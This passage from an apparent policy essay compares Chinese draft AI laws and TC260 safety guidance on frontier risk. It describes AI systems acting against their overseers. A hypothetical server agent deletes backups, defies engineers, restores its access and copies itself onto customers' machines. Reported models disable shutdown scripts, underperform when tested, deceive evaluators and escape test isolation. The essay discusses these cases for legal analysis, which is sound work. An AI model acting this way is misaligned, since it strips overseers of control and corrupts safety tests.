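The group itself could hardly claim that planning an attack is a "personal or family" affair, and ordinary criminal law applies whatever the AI law contains. Investigators might also use Article 65 to seize the group's computers. The group could argue that its model is still free and open-source AI and so outside the law, but a court would be unlikely to accept that.

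The result would change if the laboratory also sold access to the same model. On Han's narrower reading of the exclusion, the paid service would need an assessment before launch, and a good assessor might find out how easily the model's refusals can be removed. But the laboratory could publish the parameters a month before launching the service, and the finding would then be of little use.

### A registered model that defies its operator

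In the case the draft covers best, a company sells an AI agent that manages other firms' servers, and the state has registered the agent as critical AI. One night the agent starts deleting backups. Engineers order it to stop, but it restores its own access, copies itself to several customers' machines and keeps deleting backups.

The emergency duties in Article 56 apply at once, and the company must warn its customers under Article 55. It has arguably already broken the duty in Article 77 to ensure safety through value alignment, and also Article 9, since human supervision does little if the agent can override it. The department can order corrections and, in a serious case, suspend the business. If customers sue, Article 85 requires the company to prove that it was not at fault. Arguing that the agent acted on its own would be a weak defence, because the company built and sold the agent.

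Article 65 might even let officials seize the customers' machines, because it does not require the owner to be the offender. But getting approval takes time, and software can copy itself in minutes. China would have to rely on the international cooperation in Article 81 to deal with copies on servers abroad.

Most of these powers target companies, on the assumption that a company can still control its product. The draft does not require anyone to show before release that an agent will stop when told to, or to keep a shutdown method that the agent cannot access. If the engineers have no such method, a suspension order punishes the company without stopping the running copies of the agent.

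## Should one national law carry rules on frontier risk?

Chinese legislators could close the gaps in the CUPL draft by writing stricter duties into a comprehensive law, by passing a short law and leaving the details to regulators, or by relying for now on sector rules and technical standards. In 2024 the editor of the Beihang University journal that published the essays by Yang and colleagues said the mainstream view among scholars was that AI legislation should move faster, although scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and rules. By the autumn of 2026, four groups of scholars had published drafts of a national law, and other experts were arguing that China should not have one yet.

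### Permits before development

Zhou Hui's team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the strictest controls. Under version 1.0 of its draft, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a new National AI Office would keep a "Negative List" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit before it researched, developed or provided anything on the list. To apply, it would have to submit a security assessment and show that it had staff for safety and human supervision, technical measures to keep the AI controllable, and an emergency plan.

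| | CASS draft, version 1.0 | CUPL draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | new National AI Office | existing departments |
| Permit before development | yes, for listed AI | no |
| Power to suspend research | yes, if it may cause harm | only to correct a violation |
| Foundation models | duties for every developer, including supervision by a mostly external body | extra duties above an unstated size |
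| Who must prove they were not at fault | developers and providers of any AI | providers of critical AI |
| Highest fine | RMB 50 million or 4% of revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover |

The CASS draft would do more about models that are never released. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would still need a permit if that kind of model was on the list. If the office learned that a model had broken out of a test network, it could suspend the tests under Article 54 without first proving a violation. Article 50 would require providers of listed AI to ensure that people can intervene and take over at any time. The company whose agent kept deleting backups would have broken that rule.

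Much depends on the list, however, and the draft lets the office decide what goes on it. Under Article 23, the office would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained and used it. These criteria cover a stolen model, but they don't obviously cover one that acts against its developer without outside interference.

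The team published version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes a "risk-calibrated licensing and registry regime", so the permits remain. AI Safety in China (2025) found few refinements on safety apart from whistleblower protection. Article 70 would require companies to set up internal reporting channels and the government to open its own. It would also ban retaliation against people who report major harms, security risks or violations such as deliberately distorted safety assessments.

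This addition is valuable because a developer's own staff will usually be the first to notice that an unreleased model is dangerous. The engineer in Shanghai whose manager ignored a warning about hacking tools could have gone to the government three weeks before the attack on the hospitals.

### A short basic law, or grading by task

On 9 April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University Law School published a 13-page "AI Basic Law", while the CASS and CUPL drafts are each about 30 pages. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a basic law alongside three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the basic law is designed to leave the details to later rules.

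Article 25 of the Nanjing draft would ban certain uses of AI, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 includes systemic risk in a broader high-risk category. It covers AI that may trigger such risk through abilities like spreading content on a large scale, producing synthetic media, mobilising people or spreading across borders. These abilities suggest the drafters mainly had social disruption in mind. The article also covers activities that affect life and safety, so a regulator could still classify a model that designs pathogens as high-risk. But nothing in the list refers to models that deceive testers or resist shutdown.

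Zhejiang University followed on 24 September 2026 with a draft of 99 articles, cut down from 174. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented it, said in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that AI risk does not come from how powerful a machine is. In his view it comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable it is and the task people give it. The draft therefore grades all three:

- ability to act, in four levels from assistance to autonomous execution, judged by such things as access to tools and power to change the digital or physical world;
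- reliability, also in four levels, judged partly by whether people can take over and whether the system stays within its limits;
- the task, in three levels, judged by how many people it could harm, how badly and whether the harm is reversible.

Sun described no separate category for frontier models. His scale for ability to act is closer to what makes an AI agent dangerous than a parameter count is, and he wants regulators to repeat the grading as models change. But the draft assesses a system for a particular use, and a system that escapes control may do something outside that use. An agent given the low-impact job of tidying a company's files could still break into a hospital's network. Misuse raises the same problem, since the criminal chooses the task. Sun acknowledged that the team had yet to work out how to test reliability and how large a mismatch is too large.

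Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Its drafters are therefore unlikely to favour anything like the CASS permits.

### Sector rules first

Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a single law altogether. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the reasons given were that conditions were "not ripe" for unified national legislation and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

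Zhi Zhenfeng, one of the main advocates of waiting, made a fuller case in a July 2026 interview with 法治日报 (Legal Daily). Zhi is a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, the same institute that employs Zhou Hui and produced the strictest draft. Zhi argued that China's short, targeted rules have already dealt with problems such as the abuse of facial recognition. Zhi also argued that AI has so many uses that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local laws can show what a national law should contain.

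Zhi said that before passing a comprehensive law, legislators must understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work in practice. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, put more weight on a general framework that would settle who decides what and by which procedure. English readers can easily miss the difference because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines their answers without naming the speaker.

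Sector rules are sensible for medical software or self-driving cars but suit frontier risk less well, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. Zhi's condition about understanding AI is also hard to apply to frontier risk, because nobody can yet fully explain why large models behave as they do. That is a good reason to require tests now and to create a power to stop development.

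Still, China can make rules about development without a comprehensive law. On 2 April 2026, ten government bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The CUPL draft would require its own assessment only before release.

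### Zhang Linghan's change of order

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law as in preparation. The 2025 plan mentioned only "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan defended the change in essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily. According to AI Safety in China (2025), she argued that China was moving to a more integrated strategy and had not given up on legislation. Under this strategy, it could add AI provisions to laws already under revision (such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law), pass short regulations on specific problems, and work towards a comprehensive law later.

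Zhang's 2025 position changes the order of her 2024 proposal more than its aim. She had wanted a general law first, with details to follow, but now accepted that many of the details would come first. The order matters a great deal for frontier risk because China has no law on training powerful models to which legislators could add a clause, as they can with assisted driving. In October 2026 Zhang still expected a national law, telling Liaowang in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) that local laws were preparing the way for one.

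Her views on open-source AI changed more. The 2024 draft exempts free and open-source AI without conditions. In May 2025 Zhang and He Jiaxin warned that open models could become "breeding grounds" for misuse if someone fine-tuned them or removed their safeguards. They wanted to reserve exemptions for non-profit developers who do more than release a model's trained parameters. These developers would also have to publish risk assessments, build in safeguards and fix weaknesses that users report. A laboratory that released a powerful model without testing it would lose its exemption. Some of these conditions would be hard to meet, since a developer cannot patch copies that other people run on their own computers.

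### Guidance on models that deceive their testers

China's official guidance now deals with loss of control much more directly than the CUPL draft does. On 14 September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the third version of its AI safety framework, working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not law, and state television called it guidance without mandatory force in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

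TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model trying to complete a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation through a badly configured test environment and entered real systems.

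Article 77 of the CUPL draft does not mention any of this behaviour. It requires developers of general AI to assess their systems regularly and report the results. This duty works only if the assessments show what the systems can do. If a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms on hacking tasks, the developer could honestly report a reassuring result and still comply with the duty. TC260 says that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety testing.

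Article 77 of the draft would create a legal duty backed by fines, while TC260's framework creates no legal duty. A department enforcing Article 77 could test for the risks the framework warns about. The framework also covers open-source models, which the draft exempts.

### Can a statute keep pace?

Critics of a single law are right that AI can quickly overtake legislation. When Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022, the public had barely heard of large models. Those laws focused on developing the industry, as Wen Yuheng, a colleague of Zhang's at CUPL, told Liaowang. TC260 has issued a new framework every year since 2024, and Wen links the latest one to models' shift since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The National People's Congress is unlikely to amend a statute that often.

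Newer rules can also fail to address frontier risk. Several provinces and cities were drafting AI laws in 2026, and Liaowang linked their provisions on explainability to recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training. Jiangsu's draft would give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance. That right would help someone refused a loan but do little about an agent that escapes from a test.

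Slow permits would be a practical problem under the CASS draft. The office would have up to 45 days to decide on a complete application and could take 10 more. Because a company would have to reapply when technical improvements change the risks, a developer that released a stronger model every two months could have an application pending almost all the time.

A statute could still leave changeable details to regulators. The CASS office could update its list, the CUPL draft lets departments adjust their grading, and Article 24 of CASS version 3.0 would require the government to review rules that hinder innovation or weaken safety. A duty to test powerful models, or a power to stop a dangerous training run, would have made as much sense in 2023 as in 2026.

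A more serious objection is that if the law contains only principles and the detailed rules take years to follow, companies will have few concrete duties in the meantime. This risk is greatest with the Nanjing draft, which leaves the most to later rules.

### Can guidance bind a developer?

Guidance can have practical force when a company needs something from a regulator. In April 2025 China finalised three national standards on the security of generative AI, all officially "recommended". Providers have to submit material such as keyword libraries and test data when they register their services, so AI Safety in China considers the standards to be requirements in practice.

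These standards do not cover frontier risk. They list 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of socialist values. An early preparatory document mentioned frontier risks, but the standard-setters removed the passage and did not restore it. So developers have a much stronger reason to follow the standards on content than to follow TC260's warnings about loss of control.

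Wen said companies might follow the framework anyway because regulators can use it as a yardstick and users will trust a company that complies. The yardstick could work well at registration, but it would be less useful for a model that a laboratory never offers to the public and so might never need to register. Users' trust is a weak incentive, since users can rarely tell whether a company has tested its models for deception.

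Testing also needs to improve. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of a data centre under the cyberspace administration said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safeguards and testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and official spot checks. The framework alone gives officials no legal basis for fining a company that refuses to take part.

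Even Zhi, who prefers sector rules, wants to move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level law when the time is right, to give them more authority. TC260 also includes laws among the defences it wants against loss of control. A statute should create the duty to test and the power to intervene, and technical guidance should set out what the tests look for.

### Where the official work stands

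On 11 May 2026 the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, alongside separate laws on matters such as data, computing power and important uses of AI. The plan made a stronger commitment than in 2025. The legislature's Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. According to 法治日报, it told the responsible bodies to get on with research and drafting but left the timing of any debate open.

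On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said the government would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The word "foundational" would suit a short basic law like Nanjing's, but it is weak evidence that officials have chosen that model.

Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. These could cover training and internal use, where the CUPL draft is weak. In the remarks Caixin reported, Wang gave no date for a draft law and did not say whether it would include permits or special duties for frontier models.
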